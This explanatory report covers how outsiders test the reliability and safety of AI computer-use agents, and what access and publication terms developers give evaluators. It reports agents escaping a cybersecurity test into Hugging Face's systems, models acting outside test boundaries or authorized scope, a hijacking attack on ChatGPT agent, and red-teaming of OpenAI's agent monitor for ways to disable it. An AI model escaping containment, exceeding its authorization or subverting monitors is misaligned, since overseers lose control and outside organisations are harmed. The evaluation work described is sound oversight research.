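A user who could recognise difficult tasks in advance could do those themselves and delegate the rest. One clue is how long a task would take a person. In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20–24% of tasks that would take a skilled person less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of tasks that would take about 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any task that would take longer.

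Short tasks were harder to predict. The researchers called a task hard for agents if five models averaged a partial score below 0.3 on it, and easy if they averaged above 0.7.

| Time a person needs | Share of tasks that were hard for agents |
|---|---|
| Less than 30 minutes | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 57.4% |
| More than 2 hours | 76.3% |

Only 11.1% of the shortest tasks were easy for agents, which is probably a single task, since the percentages suggest that this group had just nine. It still makes sense that short tasks can be hard for agents, because some things that are easy for people are unusually difficult for an agent that works from screenshots.

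For example, one hotel-booking page has a moving pop-up, which a person can close by following it with the mouse. An agent takes a screenshot, correctly locates the close button and clicks there, but by then the pop-up has moved. Another agent could fail in the same way on its hundredth attempt. Users who know about this limitation can predict the failure, but those who judge the task by how easy it is for a person will probably expect the agent to succeed.

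### Four dimensions of reliability

Users could also judge an agent by its past behaviour, as engineers do with aircraft and nuclear reactors. Rabanser and colleagues borrowed from those fields to divide reliability into four dimensions:

| Dimension | Question | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Five runs of each task |
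| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Reworded instructions, tool failures and changed data formats |
| Predictability | Does its stated confidence match its results? | A confidence rating after each task |
| Safety | How often does it break the rules, and how serious are the consequences? | A model judge that reviewed the runs |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, from early 2024 releases to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 GAIA questions with tools for browsing, running code and handling files. They also acted as airline customer-service agents in 26 τ-bench tasks. The other 24 tasks were left out because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Neither test required an agent to operate a desktop with a mouse, so the results are indirect evidence about computer use.

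Consistency is separate from success in this framework. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs of a task, its consistency of outcome on that task is:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that fails all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. The overall consistency score also reflects how similar the agent's actions and use of resources were each time. The overall score is therefore more useful to a company that has to audit its procedures than to someone who wants fresh ideas for a presentation.

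The safety score combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

Severity is 0.25 for a low violation, 0.5 for a medium one and 1 for a high one. An agent with medium violations in 10% of its tasks and an agent with high violations in 5% both score 0.95. A bank would probably prefer the first agent, so it should look at the frequency and severity of violations separately. The researchers likewise left safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

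### Did reliability rise with capability?

Overall reliability improved slightly over the 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. τ-bench's tasks are more structured, which may make consistent behaviour easier, but the researchers couldn't rule out other causes.

Safety generally improved, and the newest models broke τ-bench's rules much less often than older ones. The most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds. But consistency remained low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they know more ways to approach a task. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order.

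Most models handled simulated tool failures and changed data formats well, although real disruptions may be worse. Many did less well when the researchers only reworded the instructions, so a user who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription" may get a different result. The newest models handled rewording somewhat better.

These results don't settle whether the latest agents are reliable. The study used one harness per benchmark and predates GPT-6 Astra, whose results on short desktop tasks were much more consistent than GPT-5's.

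### Does stated confidence match the results?

Rabanser and colleagues asked each agent to rate its confidence after it finished a task, then measured the calibration and discrimination of the ratings. Calibration is how closely the ratings match the success rate. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is how well the ratings separate successes from failures. The researchers measured it by comparing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher rating.

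An agent can be well calibrated and still not help users find its mistakes. Suppose it completes 70 of 100 tasks and reports 70% confidence on every one. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is the same for the 30 failures as for the 70 successes.

Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors. For research questions like GAIA's, recent agents could therefore better estimate how many of their answers were right without being better at identifying which ones.

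Grading errors can distort these measurements too. Including the faulty τ-bench tasks made the agents look less well calibrated, because an agent that was confident in a correct answer looked overconfident when the answer key was wrong.

The agents gave their ratings only after they had finished, so even an accurate rating comes too late to prevent an unwanted purchase. Ratings are more useful for work that a person can still correct. A company that has an agent draft invoices overnight could check the low-confidence drafts first, but it should also check a sample of the others before sending any.

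## What does restricted access keep researchers from finding out?

In late 2026, several companies were selling personal agents, which keep working for a user between conversations. A buyer could look up how often some of the underlying models completed ShellBench's everyday tasks, but could not find the same figure for the agents themselves. OpenAI's dots run on GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Duet runs on Claude Opus 5.5. ShellBench tested both models but, as UA.News noted, not in the harnesses inside dots, Duet or Meta's Muse.

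### The agents ShellBench left out

Koc and colleagues used harnesses that testers can install themselves, so a script could make all 900 runs for each pairing of model and harness. They list Meta's Muse harness as a candidate for a future comparison. Dots are harder to test. Each one works on its own computer in the cloud, and people reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Teams, according to *OpenAI just launched Dots* in Tom's Guide. A dot also learns from its user's feedback. Without an API, a tester would have to restore the files, the connected accounts and the agent's memory by hand before every run.

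The models' scores only roughly predict how well the products perform. Astra's success rate varied by about ten points between harnesses, and its rate in the harness that dots uses could fall outside that range. Opus 5.5's rate varied less between harnesses, from 45.1% to 49.3%, but it averaged 38.3% at low reasoning effort and 52.9% at high effort. A buyer would need to know which effort setting Anthropic uses for Duet to predict its success rate from ShellBench.

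Researchers also can't tell how well the products' own safeguards work. In one ShellBench task, the agent must flag a screenshot showing a confidential bank token and keep it from the finance team. Agents failed this requirement in 18.6% of runs, sometimes just by not mentioning the screenshot. Duet has a classifier meant to stop it from sharing credit card and government ID numbers. Only a test of Duet could show whether the classifier would also recognise the token.

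Most researchers cannot use Muse Wonder Full, one of the models that ShellBench tested. Meta provided it through a non-public connection, and Koc and colleagues had to estimate its cost from the prices of another model, Muse Wonder 1.0. Muse Wonder Full averaged 47.4%, and Muse Wonder 1.0 averaged 39.7%. Another group could repeat the Muse Wonder 1.0 result through Meta's API, but would need Meta's cooperation to repeat the Muse Wonder Full result.

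### Waiting lists and staged release

Manus's invitation codes gave its developer some control over who could publish the first reviews, and the first releases of dots and Duet had a similar effect. CBS News and Tom's Guide reported the conditions for dots, and Engadget's *How to use Claude Duet when it rolls out to you* reported those for Duet:

| | Dots | Claude Duet |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | Late September 2026 | 21 October 2026 |
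| First users | ChatGPT Pro and Business Premium subscribers, and some enterprise customers | Claude Pro and Max subscribers from a waiting list |
| Cheapest individual plan | $100 a month | $20 a month |
| Countries | "Eligible markets" | United States |

Journalists wrote about both agents without having used them. The Tom's Guide reviewer, who often tests AI agents, could not try dots because they were not included with a ChatGPT Plus account. The article instead describes the experience of an early tester, whose dot found an unsent invoice, prepared it and sent it with his approval. Engadget's writer had not tried Duet either, so could not say whether the $20 plan allowed enough use to be practical. Both articles were open about this, but their readers mostly learned what the developers said the agents could do.

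Early reviews of Duet also can't show how well it works for an ordinary subscriber, because people who apply for early access are unlikely to be typical customers. The waiting list asks for the applicant's company, type of phone and a short description of the work they want to hand over. CBS News' *Anthropic debuts Claude Duet personal AI agent. Here's what to know* reported that Anthropic was sending invitations in waves. If the company uses the descriptions to choose people, the first reports will mostly cover work that suits Duet. Even if it chooses at random, everyone on the list wanted the product enough to sign up.

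The developers had reasonable grounds for starting small. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says in *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) that dots need a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI extended dots to Plus subscribers on 2 December, about two months after the launch, and credited improvements in efficiency, which fits Altman's explanation.

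Anthropic wanted feedback on how often Duet should message its users. NDTV Profit's *What Is Claude Duet?* reports that the company admitted the preview could misunderstand conversations and misjudge what was urgent, and that it was weaker at personal errands such as buying tickets. A low score for such a preview would help people decide whether to join the waiting list, but it would not be a fair assessment of the finished product.

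OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, so most outsiders couldn't use it for a few days. It held back the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, altogether. CBS News quoted an OpenAI safety executive as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar of staying within scope and authorization". Altman described it as slightly worse on a few evaluations. Outsiders can't check how much worse it was, or whether GPT-6 Astra, which runs dots, passed the same evaluations comfortably. Withholding the new model is a sensible precaution, but OpenAI could still publish the results for both.

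### Price, region and usage limits

A newsroom can afford a $100 subscription for a month, but repeated runs cost far more. At the prices Koc and colleagues used, ShellBench's 4,500 runs with Astra cost about $5,000 and the whole comparison about $20,000, excluding the model judge. Amazon Web Services paid for the computing. Testing Claude Opus 5 on 70 scientific tasks cost $7,000, or $100 per task, according to Terminal-Bench. A small research group may have to choose between testing more models and running each task more often.

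Subscribers also face usage limits. Duet shares an allowance with Anthropic's other Claude products, including Claude Code and Cowork, and its background checks and larger projects use up that allowance faster than ordinary chats. A reviewer who reaches the limit after a dozen errands can describe what happened but has too few results to estimate how reliable the agent is.

Rare failures are the hardest to detect when restricted access limits the number of runs. If an agent makes an unauthorised purchase in one of every 1,000 runs, a tester who manages 100 runs has about a 90% chance of not seeing one.

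A researcher's location can make a test impossible. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the company did not extend dots to the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland until 2 December. Before then, a researcher in Berlin could not sign up locally to test whether a dot could fill in a German tax form. Reviews by American users would have been little help, because they rarely involve German forms or payment methods. On the same day, OpenAI gave Plus subscribers in the United States access to Wallet, which lets them approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. A Plus subscriber elsewhere who tests how well dots shop may therefore be testing a different set of tools from the one American subscribers have.

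### Changes during a test

A product can change while someone is testing it. In Engadget's *Claude Duet is Anthropic's answer to Meta Muse and OpenAI Dots*, Anthropic says it is still working on Duet's judgment about when to message people and will keep adjusting it in response to feedback. Suppose a tester gets ten needless messages a day in October and three in December. Unless Anthropic announces what it changed and when, the tester can't tell whether Duet improved or less email was coming in.

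Developers have good reasons to update a consumer product quickly, especially to close a security hole, and keeping an old version online for researchers could leave its users exposed. Publishing a dated version number and a short list of changes would be a much smaller burden, and it would let reviewers state which version their results describe, even if nobody could run that version again.

### Hidden steps

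Unlike Manus's users, people who tried the preview of Duet could not view its browser while it worked. If Duet compares three suppliers and recommends the wrong one, the user may be unable to tell whether it misread a price, opened an old page or never visited the third site, so the result alone does not show what the developer should fix.

Open harnesses can have gaps in their records too. OpenClaw shortens long tool outputs in its logs, so Koc and colleagues had to exclude it from their comparison of how much text agents read from files. Token counts were missing for Gemini 4 Carbon's runs in Pi, so the researchers could not estimate their cost. A hidden browser is a more serious problem than these gaps because it affects almost every attempt to explain a failure, not just a few side questions.

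A developer may worry that competitors could learn how its harness works from full logs. A personal agent's logs can also contain private emails and medical appointments. Privacy is a good reason not to publish a customer's logs, but a much weaker reason to hide them from that customer.

### Safeguards that change the result

Safeguards can stop an agent from doing something that its model could do. Lee ran into this in July 2025 while testing ChatGPT agent on the grocery order described earlier. The model found the right button on Harris Teeter's site, and the shop correctly sent it to a login page on the website of its owner, Kroger. The agent's browser blocked that page, apparently because a safety monitor classified the address as irrelevant to the conversation, and the agent gave up after six minutes.

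Personal agents have more safeguards of this kind. While a dot looks for useful work in the background, it can read connected apps but can't send messages, change anything in the apps or control a browser. OpenAI's software also checks actions that could affect the user's accounts or share information. Duet refuses to trade securities or transfer money between accounts even when the user approves. These limits protect customers. If Duet refuses a tester's request to move $50 into a savings account, the tester shouldn't conclude that Opus 5.5 can't operate a banking website.

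When an agent doesn't leak a document, an outsider who sees only a refusal often can't tell whether the model declined or a filter stopped it. Safety researchers care which happened, because a model that declines may also decline in another company's product, while a model stopped only by a filter could leak the document in a harness without that filter.

### Websites that block agents

A website's owner can also prevent a test by blocking the agent. The Indian Express reported in *What is Claude Duet, Anthropic's personal AI agent* that a large online retailer, apparently Amazon, cited privacy and security when it blocked Muse from its shopping site soon after the agent's launch in September 2026. After the block, a trial on that site could no longer measure Muse's shopping ability.

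Amazon's chief executive had earlier said that the company was in talks with firms that wanted their agents to shop there. An agent's success on a site may therefore depend on a business agreement as well as ability. A benchmark that uses copies of websites can't show which agreements exist.

### Terms of service and the safe-harbor proposal

Researchers could lose their accounts for running some tests. For example, to find out whether instructions hidden in a web page can hijack an agent, a researcher has to plant such instructions and see what the agent does. The developer may not be able to tell this test from a real attack.

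*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, argues that company rules discourage such research. Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. When the paper was published in March 2024, the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and others prohibited common techniques, such as bypassing a model's safeguards. The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. In the case they describe, an artist reported that Midjourney's image generator had a plagiarism problem. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning, and the artist quickly lost hundreds of dollars in fees.

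Researchers may also fear lawsuits. In the United States, a developer could try to sue them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to computers, or under a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act on getting around technical protections. Longpre and colleagues cite an example from generative AI. When the New York Times sued OpenAI, the company responded by alleging that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

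They propose two voluntary commitments:

- **A legal safe harbor.** The developer promises not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. These usually include keeping the details confidential for a set period, typically 90 days.
- **A technical safe harbor.** The developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise such researchers' accounts. Either a trusted university or non-profit approves researchers in advance, or the developer offers a transparent appeal after a suspension.

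The legal commitment would mean little if the developer alone decided who was acting in good faith. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over that decision in their policies at the time.

One objection to protecting researchers is that attackers would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which the developer or a court could examine afterwards. This reply works well for lawsuits but less well for suspensions, because a developer may have to decide about a suspicious account while a possible attack is under way. Longpre and colleagues accept that it is difficult to tell attackers from researchers, so they suggest approving researchers in advance. But a developer that approved only a few friendly partners could still exclude its critics.

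The evidence for a chilling effect comes partly from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues. These people had gone ahead with their work, so the sample leaves out anyone who was deterred and can't show how many tests were never run.

After reading an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI added "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" to its safe harbor for security research, although Longpre and colleagues still found the scope ambiguous.

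Computer-use agents raise a further difficulty because they act on other companies' websites. OpenAI can promise not to sue a researcher whose agent behaves badly in an online shop, but it can't promise that the shop won't sue. Under the proposed commitment, if someone else sued, the developer would make it known that the research was in good faith, which might help in court but would not prevent the lawsuit.

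The prohibitions in the paper restrict how people use a system, not whether they may publish their results, so they pose little risk to someone who reports an ordinary mistake, such as an agent leaving out an item. Publishing is harder for researchers who find a way around a safeguard, and some told Longpre and colleagues that they did not know whether or how to publish their findings. Terms differ between products and change over time, so a tester should check for any clause on publishing benchmark results before starting.

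### What developers disclose

Developers could answer some of these questions by publishing more about their tests. For the first edition of the AI Agent Index, which describes agents as of the end of 2024, Casper and colleagues looked for 33 kinds of information on each agent. They used public sources and asked every developer for corrections, and 36% responded.

| Public information | Systems out of 67 |
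|---|---|
| Documentation | 47 |
| Code | 33 |
| A formal safety policy | 13 |
| An external safety evaluation | 6 |
| An internal safety evaluation | 5 |

Developers disclosed much more about what their agents could do than about how they had tested them for safety. The index could include only what companies had made public, so the last two figures may understate how many had run safety tests, but unpublished tests don't help customers.

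These figures are also dated, since the index predates Operator, Manus and all the personal agents of 2026. When dots launched, Tom's Guide could draw on OpenAI's account of its safety testing, which would have put dots ahead of most systems in the index. The main gap for dots was that no one outside OpenAI had checked that account.

### Is black-box access enough?

Some researchers think that even unlimited use of a product would be inadequate for a rigorous audit. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare black-box access with two deeper kinds. White-box access lets auditors examine a model's internal workings and retrain it. Outside-the-box access gives them information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the system, such as its code, training data and internal evaluations.

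Their case against relying on black-box tests has four parts:

1. A system can receive far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss unusual failures.
2. Auditors can't test the parts separately, for example by running the model without its filters.
3. Results depend on the auditors' choice of questions. A developer that knows the questions can correct the answers to those and leave the underlying fault in place.
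4. Explanations of a system's behaviour are often unreliable if they rest only on its inputs and outputs.

All four limits apply to computer-use agents. The second is the problem Lee had with the login page, and the third resembles a developer's use of a public benchmark to improve its agent. White-box methods can get around some of them. For instance, auditors who can retrain a model may uncover harmful abilities that it doesn't show in ordinary use.

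*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more value on black-box access, calling it the minimum any audit should have. It lets auditors choose new tests instead of relying on past records, without needing to understand how the system works inside. AI systems also suit this approach because auditors can query them repeatedly, and the answers reflect how the system behaves in practice.

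The two positions are compatible, since a minimum can be necessary without being sufficient. But the claim that AI systems are easy to query repeatedly fits a chatbot with an API better than a personal agent with a waiting list and a usage limit. The claim that the answers reflect real behaviour assumes that the auditor tests the version customers use, with the same harness and safeguards.

Developers have sometimes argued that outside testing makes deeper access unnecessary. In 2021, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as input and output tests. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google has a point when a researcher wants to know whether an agent enters the right number in a spreadsheet, because the researcher can check the finished file without seeing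 the source code. The claim is much weaker when the researcher wants to know why the agent failed, or whether it would still be safe without a filter.

Trade secrets are a more serious objection to deeper access. As *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out, the more access auditors have, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system. Casper and colleagues suggest ways to reduce this risk, such as letting auditors run tests on a model without being able to copy it. Many questions about computer-use agents can be answered with less access. Testers could explain many more failures if Anthropic gave them Duet's version number, its effort setting and a record of when a safeguard intervened, and a competitor would learn little from this about how to build Opus 5.5.

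## How do outside evaluators get deeper access, and on what terms?

A few outside groups see far more of an AI system than its paying customers do. They nearly always need the developer's agreement, and the terms affect what they can find and what they can tell the public.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | What the evaluator sees | How long it lasts | Who pays | Who controls publication |
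|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher access programme | The developer, from applicants | Usually models, through the API | Until the credits run out | The developer gives credits, and the researcher pays for the rest | The researcher, within the terms of service |
| Testing before release | The developer, sometimes under an agreement with a government | Unreleased models, sometimes with fewer safeguards | A period before launch, sometimes continuing afterwards | A non-profit or government pays its own staff, and the developer supplies access | Depends on the contract, which may require the developer's approval |
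| Embedded evaluation | The developer | Internal models, code, records and some staff | Three weeks to four months in OpenAI's pilots | Often the evaluator, with computing and devices from the developer | The evaluator writes the report, and the developer can redact it |

### Researcher access programmes

Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have given approved researchers free API credits. The researcher picks the tasks and the harness, and normally doesn't need the company's approval to publish. Credits could make a test like ShellBench affordable for a small group.

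But a researcher with credits still has only black-box access and learns nothing about the harness inside ChatGPT Work. A safe harbor would protect that researcher's account but reveal nothing more about the product. The company also decides who gets the credits, as with Manus's invitation codes.

### Testing before release

Outsiders who test a system before release may find problems while the developer can still fix them or delay the launch. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported in 2024 that the two companies would give the institute, part of the US Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. The institute has since become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain has a similar body, the AI Security Institute. Taxpayers fund both, but their agreements with developers are voluntary.

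OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how CAISI got early access to ChatGPT agent, learned how the system worked, and later attacked the released product. CAISI found two vulnerabilities that could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless. It then combined the vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the agent, and the combination worked about half the time.

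A journalist ordering groceries with ChatGPT agent would have been unlikely to discover this. The team included specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents, and early access gave them time to study the system. But this account of the test comes from OpenAI, which decided how much to include.

Developers sometimes give outside evaluators several versions of a model. OpenAI wrote in response to a survey by the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside evaluators had received early versions of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. Evaluators with both can check whether a problem they found in an early version remains in the final candidates.

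METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that evaluates AI models for safety risks, has tested models for several developers. For its June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received API access to the final model, a "railfree" version, and the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers). OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness.

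METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post about the results. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, which matters to readers because a company's communications team has an interest in how the results sound.

Some evaluators review a developer's documents instead of testing a model. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's 2025 assessment of the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work. METR received an unredacted copy, a draft of an internal review and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. This kind of review can expose weak reasoning, but it relies largely on evidence the company has already collected.

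Anthropic's cooperation did not guarantee METR's approval. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research and development in another Anthropic risk report and found the section's conclusion inadequately supported. One objection was that Anthropic had relied on a survey about the use of its model, and that the survey's sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about overall risk.

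Developers can give outside evaluators access to unreleased models even when no launch is planned. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. With that statement, readers can trust a redacted report more than if they had to guess what was missing.

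### The METR and Redwood Research pilot at OpenAI

From 21 July to 11 August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each placed one researcher inside OpenAI. The researchers examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, mainly to find out how much of the agents' activity it covered and whether an agent could disable or subvert it.

In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) describe their access as deep. They could use OpenAI's internal code and documentation and see the monitor's prompts and settings. They also interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. An API customer could not have answered their research questions, because the monitoring system isn't part of any product OpenAI sells.

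The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that, for security, both researchers had an escort on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

The researchers wrote a 61-page internal report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary and gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information from it. In some earlier evaluations, they could independently disclose what kind of material a company had redacted, but this time they could not. They said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

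The researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI got a detailed list of faults from people who had read its code, but the public got much less, because readers of the summary can't examine the evidence behind it or check the patches. The findings also describe the system only as it was on 21 July and earlier, since OpenAI was already expanding it during the pilot.

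In a similar exercise at Anthropic earlier in the year, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the company's monitoring and security systems. According to METR (2026), Anthropic received a 26-page report and some METR staff received a redacted copy. METR published more detailed findings in May. A private report can therefore lead to fuller publication once the company has had time to fix the faults.

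### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during a cybersecurity exercise and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let outsiders investigate. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another non-profit initially had only two days on site, and that further invitations brought the total to six.

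The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' findings often lacked key details or were wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. With more time, people could have read more of the records. A developer can therefore limit an investigation's depth by keeping it short, even if investigators can see every file.

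The summer's incidents also made some kinds of testing harder to arrange. Cyber evaluations sometimes use a model with lowered safeguards to find out what it could do without them. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two external testing partners had identified incidents in which models acted outside a test's intended boundaries. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations that summer and later resumed them.

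Anthropic's halt was a reasonable precaution, since an agent that escapes from a test can harm a real organisation whoever runs the test. But while it lasted, outsiders could not check the abilities that had prompted it. The halt did not stop all outside testing. METR's *Updates* lists a pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September.

Developers also worry that evaluators working inside one company could take its secrets to a rival, Reuters reported in the Straits Times story. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an API key for public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had not reached any sensitive information. These security incidents make rules about company devices easier to defend, but they don't justify refusing access altogether.

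### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic committed to do so. Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

Later that month, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and safeguards, and that both companies expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic said embedded specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's" but that the details were still undecided.

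Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to an October Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The METR employees could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

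Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings. It could require narrowly defined redactions, which METR could question publicly without revealing the withheld information. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three levels of access:

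| Level | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A narrowly defined investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can challenge redactions publicly |
| 3 | Similar to an employee's | Similar to level 2 |

METR has the third level. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the first level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Only METR could publish a damaging result without Anthropic's permission, though a press release might describe both as "independent evaluators".

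### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needed. These could include source code, training data and monitoring systems. OpenAI also linked the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls.

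| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them | Agreed models, periods and questions |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | No publication about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

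Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding good results. Alignment roughly means that a model behaves as its developers intend. None of the four projects aims to measure how often ChatGPT Work completes an expense claim. Investigating misbehaviour first makes sense after the Hugging Face incident, but a buyer who wants a success rate will have to get it elsewhere.

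Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its people would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will be able to see relevant code, training data and intermediate versions of the models, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may talk to.

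thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's terms for publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something in a conversation with an employee, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may reveal that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions. Suppose an engineer mentions that the company ignored a failed safety test. Apollo would need to find a record of the test or OpenAI's confirmation before it could report the failure.

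Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment, while OpenAI covers the computing and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends. These staff will have access to a handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, safety documents and many records of earlier runs.

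Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot and will report which requests OpenAI approved and refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can't tell the public what it finds in models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though outsiders may know least about those models.

Critics argued that the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Talking to staff helps outsiders find questions they would not have thought to ask. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no common standards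 yet, that assessors could ask to speak to more people, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce supports the critics on the main point, since it describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still keep Altman's promise, but it did not do so in November.

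thezvi welcomed the projects but noted a gap in what they cover, because none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR had also proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than the one OpenAI agreed to. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI gave each evaluator different terms and had the final say on much of what they could investigate. Different terms are reasonable when the projects differ, since someone who studies training data may not need to interview the sales staff. The second objection is harder to answer, because a company that defines the scope can leave out the question it least wants answered.

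### Legal powers and audit duties

An evaluator that relies on a voluntary agreement has little recourse if the developer doesn't renew it. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that don't depend on the developer's consent. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind of model inside ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork. It can demand documents and evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate serious risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses.

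These powers change who chooses the evaluator and who decides what the evaluator needs to see. They don't guarantee frequent testing. They also don't guarantee full publication, because the Commission has to protect trade secrets. They weren't designed to help a small business choose the best agent for handling invoices.

Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. A requirement can make outside review routine, even without a scandal to prompt it. Its value will depend on who selects and pays the auditors and what they can publish. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* notes that critics of private AI auditing point to conflicts of interest in accountancy and want state regulation instead.

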